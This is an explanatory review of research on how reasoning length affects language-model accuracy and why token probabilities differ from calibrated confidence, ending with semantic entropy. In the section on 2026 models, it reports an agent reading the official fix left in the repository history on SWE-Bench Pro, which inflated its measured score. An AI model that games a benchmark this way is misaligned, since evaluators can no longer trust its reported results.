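However, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. Ghosal and colleagues measured a steep decline on GSM8K, but they tested much smaller models and lengthened the reasoning far more. They repeatedly inserted "Wait" to keep the model from stopping, whereas Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning in the prompt, which lengthens it modestly and lets the model stop.

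### Right answers that the model abandons

A model that reasons for longer can change right answers to wrong ones, which average accuracy doesn't show. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing on two open models with 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and checked their answers every 500 tokens up to 16,000. DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2% right at 500 tokens, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. They report that from about 7,000 tokens on, more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They read 80 of the harmful flips, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one case it correctly counted 220 possibilities, wrote that it might have counted too many, and changed the answer to 198.

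The evidence for the small decline after 12,000 tokens is weak, so it is much harder to believe than the large rise before it. With one answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy can only change in steps of 1.7 points, so a drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. The flip counts are also inconsistent. The paper describes them as totals from each budget up to 16,000 tokens, but it lists 31 harmful flips from 1,000 tokens on and 79 from 12,000 on, which is impossible because the first range includes the second.

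In the same experiments, the best length depended on the problem. On MATH-500, a set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and about 7,500 on the hardest. A fixed budget will therefore be too long for some questions or too short for others.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish wasteful overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning after finding the right answer but still gives it, from harmful overthinking, where it switches to a wrong one. They cut each chain of thought off after every step and made the model answer from what it had written. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open model Qwen3 got 37.0% right with no reasoning and 55.8% with its normal reasoning. On another 22.1%, it reached the right answer at some step but finished with a wrong one. Stopping at the right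 step every time would therefore have raised its score to 77.9%.

No real system can achieve that, because the rule needs to know the right answer. The rule also counts lucky guesses as correct. GPQA offers four options, so a model that wavers between them will often land on the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues partly address this problem. In their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11% of solved questions).

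Stopping sooner doesn't solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues stopped models on the image tests once the answer had stayed the same for two steps, which cut the reasoning from 17.2 steps to 5.1. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions on which a model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Some answers that had stopped changing were still wrong, and some of the reasoning that the rule cut off would have corrected a mistake.

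### Long chains and hard questions

When a model chooses how long to reason, its wrong answers tend to have longer chains of thought than its right ones. Difficult questions produce both long chains and errors, so this pattern doesn't show that the length caused the errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes 8,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. Its long chains will be much less accurate than its short ones, even if stopping them early would lower the 40% further.

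This affects some of the evidence for overthinking. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also measured accuracy on chains that grew long without any forcing. It was 52.1% for chains of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for chains of 12,000 to 16,000. They take this as confirmation that overthinking happens naturally, but the longest chains probably came from the hardest problems, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

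To control for question difficulty, Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to every question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks, so that each rank contained the same questions. On the counting task with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1 got about 70% right with its shortest reasoning chains and about 30% with its longest.

Even so, the length may be a symptom of the error. A chain with an early mistake can grow long because the model tries to correct it, an explanation that Metel and colleagues trace to the research that introduced budget forcing. Forcing the length avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter sets it. But it also makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped, which is unusual for the model and may cause errors of its own. Neither kind of experiment fully answers the practical question of how the same model would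 perform with a somewhat larger or smaller budget.

### Facts the model never learned

Some questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, require knowing a fact and hardly any calculation. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on such questions without access to search. Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed.

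Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Other models, which had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, began to answer questions they had previously declined. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, went from low to high reasoning effort, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort.

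The chains of thought suggest how this happens. In one, gpt-oss-20b proposed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", mentioned sources it couldn't consult, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Across a set of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. The high-effort chains were so much longer that the answer may not have appeared after fewer tokens. But the model still had most of the chain left to gather support for its guess, and it kept returning to the wrong answer.

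Zhao and colleagues also explain why reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Everything a model writes comes from its parameters and the question. Reasoning can rearrange the information there, but it can't add any. They make this precise with a standard result called Fano's inequality. If a question has $m$ equally likely candidate answers, and the model contains $I$ bits of information about which is right, then however long it reasons,

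$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

For a stranger's birthday, with 365 candidates and no information, the chance of being wrong is at least 88%. A blind guess is actually wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but it holds however long the model reasons and however many samples it draws. The bound applies when nothing else the model knows gives a clue to the fact. For many real facts the model does have clues, and it can sometimes work out the answer from them.

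Reasoning helps when the fact is in the model but hard to retrieve. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% at low effort, while the share it answered incorrectly fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. The gain was larger on questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. A little reasoning seems to be enough, because raising the effort above low added almost nothing.

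If the model lacks a fact, it needs to look it up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### One long chain or several short ones

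A developer with a limit of 16,000 tokens can let the model write one long chain of reasoning, or divide the tokens among several chains and take a vote on the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds a third option, searching among partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. It warns against treating the three as a single "budget", because they fail in different ways.

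Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 15 chains will be right 79% of the time. If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 21% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Chains from the same model are never fully independent, so real gains are smaller than those calculated here.

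In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, voting across separate chains was much more accurate than one forced chain with the same total number of tokens. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting with 16,000 tokens raised accuracy by about 10 points over a single normal chain, to roughly 92%, while a forced chain of 16,000 tokens lowered it by about 12 points, to roughly 70%. But the forced chain had peaked at 87.3% with only 1,100 tokens. Voting beat that peak by about 5 points, using nearly 15 times as many tokens.

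Separate chains also have a weakness on harder problems, because none can build on another's progress. In tests by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-32B got 37.8% of the AIME problems right with 2,000 tokens and 55.8% with 12,000. Six chains of 2,000 tokens would use as many tokens as one of 12,000, but each would have the lower accuracy, and voting can't produce a solution that no chain had room to finish. It makes sense to give each chain enough room to finish normally before using any remaining tokens for more chains.

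Voting doesn't supply missing facts either. When Zhao and colleagues took 15 samples instead of one, o3-mini's accuracy didn't change, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by only 4 points on SimpleQA. Wrong answers did fall, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote more often. That is useful, and it is related to using agreement among samples to measure doubt.

### Gains and declines in 2026 models

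Most of the studies of decline used models from 2025 or small open ones. Tests of newer models mostly vary the effort setting, which leaves the model free to stop, and raising it can still produce large gains. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) measures scientific judgment in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.62 at its default effort, using about 3,500 tokens, and 0.93 at maximum effort, using about 76,000. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with more reasoning. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents on spatial tasks, Claude Opus 5 also did better at maximum effort than at low effort, using about 3.4 times as many tokens.

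Reasoning for longer helps less on simple language tasks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference to strong models, which were already right about 95% of the time, but it raised the accuracy of the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%.

| Test | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
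|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (*From Pixels to BFS*) | GPT-5.5 | 15 solved (none) | 96 solved (medium) |
| Scientific judgment (*SciResearch-Eval*) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.62 (default) | 0.93 (max) |
| Scientific judgment (*SciResearch-Eval*) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.56 (default) | 0.89 (max) |
| Spatial tasks (*Mine Odyssey*) | Claude Opus 5 | 35.0% (low) | 50.6% (max) |
| Word meanings (*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*) | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% (low) | 95.6% (xhigh) |
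| Word meanings (*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*) | Grok 4.3 | 93.1% (low) | 92.9% (high) |

More reasoning still sometimes lowers scores. In *From Pixels to BFS*, a Claude Sonnet model solved six mazes without reasoning and two with low-effort reasoning, though numbers that small could easily differ by chance. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. Each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest.

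That doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures. Each model tried each task only once per effort level, and an agent can fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. When Sun and colleagues examined four runs per task on another test, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. But they also mention the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so the question remains open.

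Gains from longer reasoning can also be misleading. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, part of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent improvement in reasoning came from searching more thoroughly for the answer. The files given to the agent sometimes included the official fix in their history, and the model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at its highest effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

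These tests of frontier models did not show the steep decline seen in 2025, but they also did not recreate the conditions that produced it. Nobody outside the companies can insert "Wait" into a hidden chain of thought, and the effort tests did not include irrelevant details designed to mislead. A 2026 model may know more than GPT-5 did, but it still can't reason its way to an isolated fact that it never learned.

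## Why next-token probability is not confidence in the answer

Extra reasoning helps on some questions and wastes tokens or does harm on others, so a system that rations it needs a way to identify doubtful answers. Using next-token probabilities for this would take little extra computation, since the model already produces them, but they are probabilities of tokens, while a user wants the probability that the answer is right. The two can differ widely, even in a model that predicts text very well.

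### Adding up the wordings

The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer usually has many possible wordings, so its probability is the sum over all the texts that express it. Researchers at Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this as

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=a} p(z \mid x)$$

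where $x$ is the question, $z$ is a complete text, and $B_x$ is a rule that assigns each text to the answer it expresses. For mathematics, the rule can be a short program that extracts the final number. For open questions, they had another language model do it.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it can give only four responses: "Canberra" with probability 0.28, "It's Canberra" with 0.22, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.20, and "Sydney" with 0.30. The most likely response is "Sydney", which is wrong. But the three responses that name Canberra have a combined probability of 0.70, more than twice that of "Sydney".

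This affects which answer the model gives as well as how sure it seems. Each of the four texts starts with a different token, so greedy decoding picks "Sydney" every time, while sampling at temperature 1 gives Canberra 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, Canberra's share falls to 65%, if the first token determines the rest of the text. Its share falls because a lower temperature favours the most probable single option, and the right answer's probability is split among three.

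The entropy is 1.98 bits over the four texts but 0.88 bits over the two answers. The difference of 1.10 bits is uncertainty about how to phrase "Canberra". If the model always phrased that answer as the bare name, the entropy over texts would drop to 0.88 bits, though the model would be no surer of the capital. A score based on whole texts therefore makes a model look less certain on questions that allow more ways to phrase the reply.

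When the model reasons first, the sum also has to cover every chain of thought $r$ that could lead to the answer:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid r, x)$$

One run of the model gives a single term of this sum. *PiCSAR* (2025) chooses among several chains by scoring each one with the logarithms of the two factors, the probability of the reasoning and the probability of the answer given that reasoning. This can help rank chains, but even the exact product of the factors is only one chain's contribution to the answer's probability.

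Nobody can compute the whole sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) makes the problem manageable by keeping at most ten important tokens from the reasoning, changing one at a time, and considering only alternatives with a probability above 1%. A simpler method is to sample texts in proportion to their probability. The share of samples that name Canberra then estimates the 0.70.

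### One decisive choice in a long solution

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution to a problem. Early on it chooses between two methods, and the one it picks has a probability of 0.55. Each of the other 199 tokens has a probability of 0.99. There are two standard ways to turn these numbers into one score, both of which Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) examine in *The Cost of Reasoning*. One is the product, and the other is the average per token, which is usually a geometric mean:

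$$\prod_{i=1}^{200} p_i = 0.55 \times 0.99^{199} \approx 0.074, \qquad \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{200} p_i\Bigr)^{1/200} \approx 0.987$$

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of writing exactly this text. Their average is close to 1 because 199 of the 200 tokens were easy to predict. Neither number is the probability of the answer, which is 0.55 if the small departures would change only the wording and the other method leads to a different answer.

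The two scores have little to do with that figure, as variations on the example show. In each row below, every token other than the choice of method has a probability of 0.99, and picking a different token at any of those positions changes only the wording.

| Solution | Average per token | Product | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, the other method gives a different answer | 0.987 | 0.074 | 0.55 |
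| 200 tokens, the other method gives the same answer | 0.987 | 0.074 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 tokens, the other method gives a different answer | 0.989 | 0.000024 | 0.55 |
| 200 tokens, no choice of method | 0.990 | 0.134 | 1.00 |

The first two solutions have identical token probabilities, so no formula that uses only those probabilities could distinguish them. They differ in where the other path would have led, and the model never wrote that path.

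### Forking tokens

Real chains of thought have this uneven pattern. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens generated by the open model Qwen3-8B as it worked on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the value for an even choice between two tokens (0.69 in natural-logarithm units). The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", which link one part of an argument to the next. The most certain ones were mainly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

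"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and tests whether the model's reasoning branches at them by giving them a different temperature from the other tokens. Lowering the temperature of the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others, while raising it for the others could make the model write nonsense. Variation at the high-entropy tokens therefore seems useful to the model, but the test doesn't show that varying each one leads to a different solution, let alone a different answer.

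Many high-entropy tokens probably don't reflect uncertainty about how to solve the problem. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning tokens by their function, using phrases such as "let's try a different approach" that recur across many solutions. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served planning. The rest often reflected different ways to phrase a step or carry out a calculation. The 10% may be an underestimate, since the list of phrases was not meant to be complete. Still, entropy can be as high when a model is choosing between "so" and "thus" as when it is choosing between two methods.

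Training also affects which tokens appear at these points. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained models to decide whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact. Models that had first learned from worked examples had forking tokens related to the task, while those trained only by reinforcement learning tended to have generic connectors such as "but" and "because". Reinforcement learning mostly leaves the uncertain points where they were. When Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions stayed the same.

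Averaging token entropy over a whole chain therefore mostly measures how predictable the prose is. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an open model not trained for long reasoning, wrote solutions of about 602 tokens to multiple-choice questions from GPQA, and only one of those tokens was the answer. In a sample of these solutions, leaving out the answer token changed the average entropy only from 0.2232 to 0.2237, although entropy at the answer token itself was 0.0536. Bahuguna had tried to use the average to decide which questions to put to a vote among 64 samples, but the rule had almost no benefit for this model.

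### Scores that mostly measure length

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token, so it penalises long answers regardless of their quality. Averaging over the tokens removes that penalty but not every effect of length, and some of the more complex scores reintroduce the penalty.

DeepConf discards weak chains before a vote. It averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest window average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Ghosal and colleagues forced to reason for longer. Mallappa compared right and wrong chains only within the same problem, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results.

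| AUROC for picking out right chains | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of token confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shorter chain worked at least as well as using the confidence score, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. This is partly a statistical effect, because a model's token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer chain has more chances to drift low. As the chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on MATH-500, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens into random order, which removes the slow drift, reduced that fall to 0.15.

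That result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong chains to compare. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a similar effect in a signal that doesn't use probabilities. Counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" identified Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after adjusting for chain length. Long chains contain more of these words and also tend to come from harder problems.

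Length can be a useful warning sign, but a system that uses it should count tokens directly. A complicated confidence score has to outperform a token count before anyone can conclude that it measures anything other than length.

### The answer token after reasoning

Reading only the probability of the answer token keeps the reasoning from diluting the answer in an average, but this probability didn't reflect the model's doubt either. Bahuguna also compared the probability of the letter that the model chose with that of the next-best letter. The test used 64 solutions per question and focused on those that disagreed with the most common answer to the same question, where the odds should have been low if the answer token reflected doubt. On questions set aside for the test, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter in these solutions were at least 780 million to one.

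By the time the model writes the answer letter, the preceding text has usually determined it. If a solution ends "so the energy is 4.2 joules, which is option", the next token is nearly certain, even if an earlier step was close to a coin flip. In the formula for the answer's probability, $p(a \mid r, x)$ is close to 1 for every chain, and the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes. Bahuguna infers this from the near-certainty at the end and did not observe when the answer became fixed.

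Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. As its reasoning approached the wrong conclusion, the probability of "3" rose above what it had been without reasoning. Across their tests, the probabilities of the answer tokens often gave the best ranking of right and wrong answers when the model replied immediately, but a much worse one when it reasoned first.

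Althoubi reports that the relationship between the answer token's probability and correctness can even reverse. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the answer token's log probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi concludes that confidence at the answer token predicts errors once the model reasons. The weights don't support a conclusion that strong, because a signal that overlaps with the other five can receive a negative weight even if, on its own, higher values are associated with correct answers.

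The answer token's probability carries a little information about whether the answer is right. Across all of Bahuguna's questions, the odds on that token exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82% of right solutions and 76% of wrong ones, so the probability helps slightly to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. But there was no detectable difference between right and wrong solutions to the same question. The probability could therefore help decide which questions deserve more reasoning, but not which of two conflicting solutions to choose.

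Entropy over several sampled answers was much steadier than entropy at the answer tokens in Althoubi's tests. Its AUROC averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 for each model, while the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across tests of a single model. Semantic entropy and other estimators extend the sampling approach to answers that a program can't compare by exact match.

### Wrong answers that the model always gives

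Even if someone could calculate the full sum, it would give the probability that the model produces an answer, not the probability that the answer is true.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", five times as written and five times with an added word such as "fair". Both models answered "heads" to every coin flip, with an average probability of at least 0.998, and 4 to every roll of the six-sided die. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt asked for a fair die. Yet both models could describe the correct distributions, the DeepSeek model in early trials where it gave its reasoning along with its answers, and GPT-4.1 in follow-up conversations.

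"Heads" is a valid reply, so a model can correctly give it a high probability as the next token, even though that probability doesn't match the chance that a coin lands heads. Some of the DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile. Its answer to the plain die prompt had an average probability of about 0.3, yet it answered 4 all five times, which should happen less than 1% of the time. The coin result and GPT-4.1's dice result don't depend on these figures.

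For questions with a right answer, the equivalent problem is an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In their tests of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample on a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

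They then tested how well several methods could distinguish right answers from each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the probability of the text had an AUROC of 0.82 when the errors varied and 0.63 when they were consistent. Entropy over the meanings of the samples had an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.46, respectively. Entropy did worse than chance on consistent errors largely because of how it is defined. It is zero when all the samples agree, so a consistent error always gets the best possible score, while some right answers get a worse one. Any method that measures only disagreement between samples will have this problem, however much it is refined.

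The measured rate of consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan, Sun and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes samples more likely to agree than at temperature 1. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, and its only rival has 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is 21% at temperature 1 and 83% at 0.5. Some of the errors they counted as consistent would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

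Agreement among samples can be a poor guide to correctness on hard questions, even when the temperature isn't low. Bahuguna sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and looked at the GPQA questions on which at least three-quarters of a model's samples gave the same answer. That answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28.6% of the time for Llama-3-8B, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

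Reasoning before answering may make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes. Reasoning also reduced errors, and agreement among samples remained a good signal overall. Agreement is therefore still useful, but unanimous answers to hard questions warrant caution.

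Newer commercial models have the same weakness. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. Most of those errors were identical in every version.

A second model can catch some consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the two commercial models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence than agreement among one model's answers, but weaker than it would be if the models' errors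 were independent.

### When a single token is the whole answer

Next-token probability comes closest to confidence when the model has to reply immediately with one token, such as A, B, C or D. Each answer then has only one wording, and there is no chain of thought that could hide an early choice. The four token probabilities, scaled to add up to one, are the probabilities of the four answers. They can still be wrong, but researchers can check whether they are calibrated. They often are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to follow instructions.

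But the letters can introduce their own bias. Althoubi recounts a test by Kaihua Ding in which reordering the options cut the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%. Some of the apparent agreement had come from a bias toward certain positions in the list. Averaging over several orders would reduce this bias but require more runs.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models can also be well calibrated on longer answers, provided that confidence is defined as the total probability of all the wordings of the most likely answer. This is surprising because base models are trained only to predict the next token.

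### How predicting text could produce calibrated answers

Their explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text, so a model lowers its loss by giving more probability to what people wrote.

Imagine a base model that is overconfident in a specific way: on the questions where its top answer has a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple correction would reduce its loss. Whenever the top answer has 70%, the model should shrink the probability of every text that expresses it, in the same proportion, until they add up to 60%, and enlarge all other texts to fill the gap. The average loss on those questions would fall by

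$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type can lower its loss. This part of the argument is a theorem, and it applies to any way of grouping texts into answers.

The next step is to assume that training finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn, so a well-trained base model should have none left. This is plausible, and weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model, but it has only partial theoretical support.

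So everything depends on whether the correction is easy to learn. The model can't adjust whole texts directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make the top answer less likely, it has to lower the probability of tokens that lead to it, starting with the very first. If $g(t)$ is the chance of ending at the top answer after writing token $t$, and $c$ is the factor by which texts with that answer should shrink relative to the others, the corrected probabilities are

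$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\bigl[\,1 + (c-1)\,g(t)\,\bigr]$$

In the Canberra example, moving from 70% to 60% requires $c = 9/14$, or about 0.64. "Sydney" never leads to Canberra, so $g$ is 0 and its weight stays at 0.30. The three openings that lead to Canberra have $g = 1$, and their combined weight falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Dividing by the new total of 0.75 gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%.

The correction is simple if the model has access to $g$, meaning that it can estimate how likely it is to end up at each answer. It doesn't have to identify the correct one. A model can plausibly make this estimate before writing anything when asked for a country's capital, but usually not when asked for a long calculation, because it hasn't yet worked out the answer. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they can estimate these probabilities from the question alone.

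### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought.

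The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all of them were, on both mathematics and factual questions. Their calibration was about the same whether they replied with a word or a sentence, as expected from a theory about the answer rather than its phrasing. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, since they were right less often but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

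The second was that reinforcement learning after the initial training could break calibration. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that score well, so the argument about predicting text no longer applies. Rewarding a model for the best answer pushes it toward giving that answer every time, even if the answer is only 60% likely to be right. Many of the instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

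The best evidence on this point comes from three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on comparisons between better and worse responses, was much less well calibrated. This suggests that the loss of calibration comes from the type of training rather than from instruction-following itself. But the third version used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it is not a direct test of the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models. In theory, such training removes the reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't necessarily cause miscalibration.

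The third prediction was that a chain of thought could break calibration even in base models, and on mathematics it did. The same base models that were calibrated when they had to answer at once became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave different wrong answers. If 60% of the samples agree on an answer that is right 98% of the time, the model's 60% confidence is far too low. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder mathematics problems.

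This is consistent with the near-certainty at the answer token. In every sample, the chain's own text can bring the probability of its answer token close to 1, even if only, say, 60% of the samples agree on the answer.

To further test the proposed cause, the researchers added a small component to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated when the component predicted this distribution well, and less so when it predicted badly, as it did when the model used chains of thought. This is a correlation across a limited number of models, but it supports the proposed cause and not just the general pattern.

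The theory is also limited because it assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the text contains the right answers. On common misconceptions, where people most need a warning, the text is often wrong, and a model that predicts it accurately will be confident in the misconception.

Most people use models in conditions where the theory doesn't predict calibration. Chat assistants have had extensive further training, often including reinforcement learning, and the strongest ones reason before they answer. Their probabilities may still help to rank answers, but a builder who wants to treat 70% as a seven-in-ten chance of being correct has to test this on questions with known answers.

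## Estimating how unsure the model is about its answer

Because a single run shows only one of the texts the model could have produced, most methods for estimating how unsure it is about its answer involve sampling several answers and comparing them, or asking the model to judge an answer it has already given. A few methods that need less computation estimate uncertainty from a single run.

### Semantic entropy

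Semantic entropy is entropy computed over the meanings of several sampled answers instead of their wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and the standard procedure comes from a 2024 paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 that counts as the model's actual answer. A program then groups the ten by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. If the question is what Australia's capital is, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" belong together, but "a city in Australia" belongs in a different group because it doesn't imply that the answer is Canberra.

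The program uses another language model to check whether one answer entails another. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison requires two checks, one in each direction.

The last step is to give each group a probability and calculate the entropy. The simplest way is to count. If five samples fall into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and

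$$H = -0.4\log_2 0.4 \;-\; 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \;\approx\; 0.53 + 1.39 \;=\; 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

Five samples that all agree would give 0 bits, and five that all differ would give 2.32.

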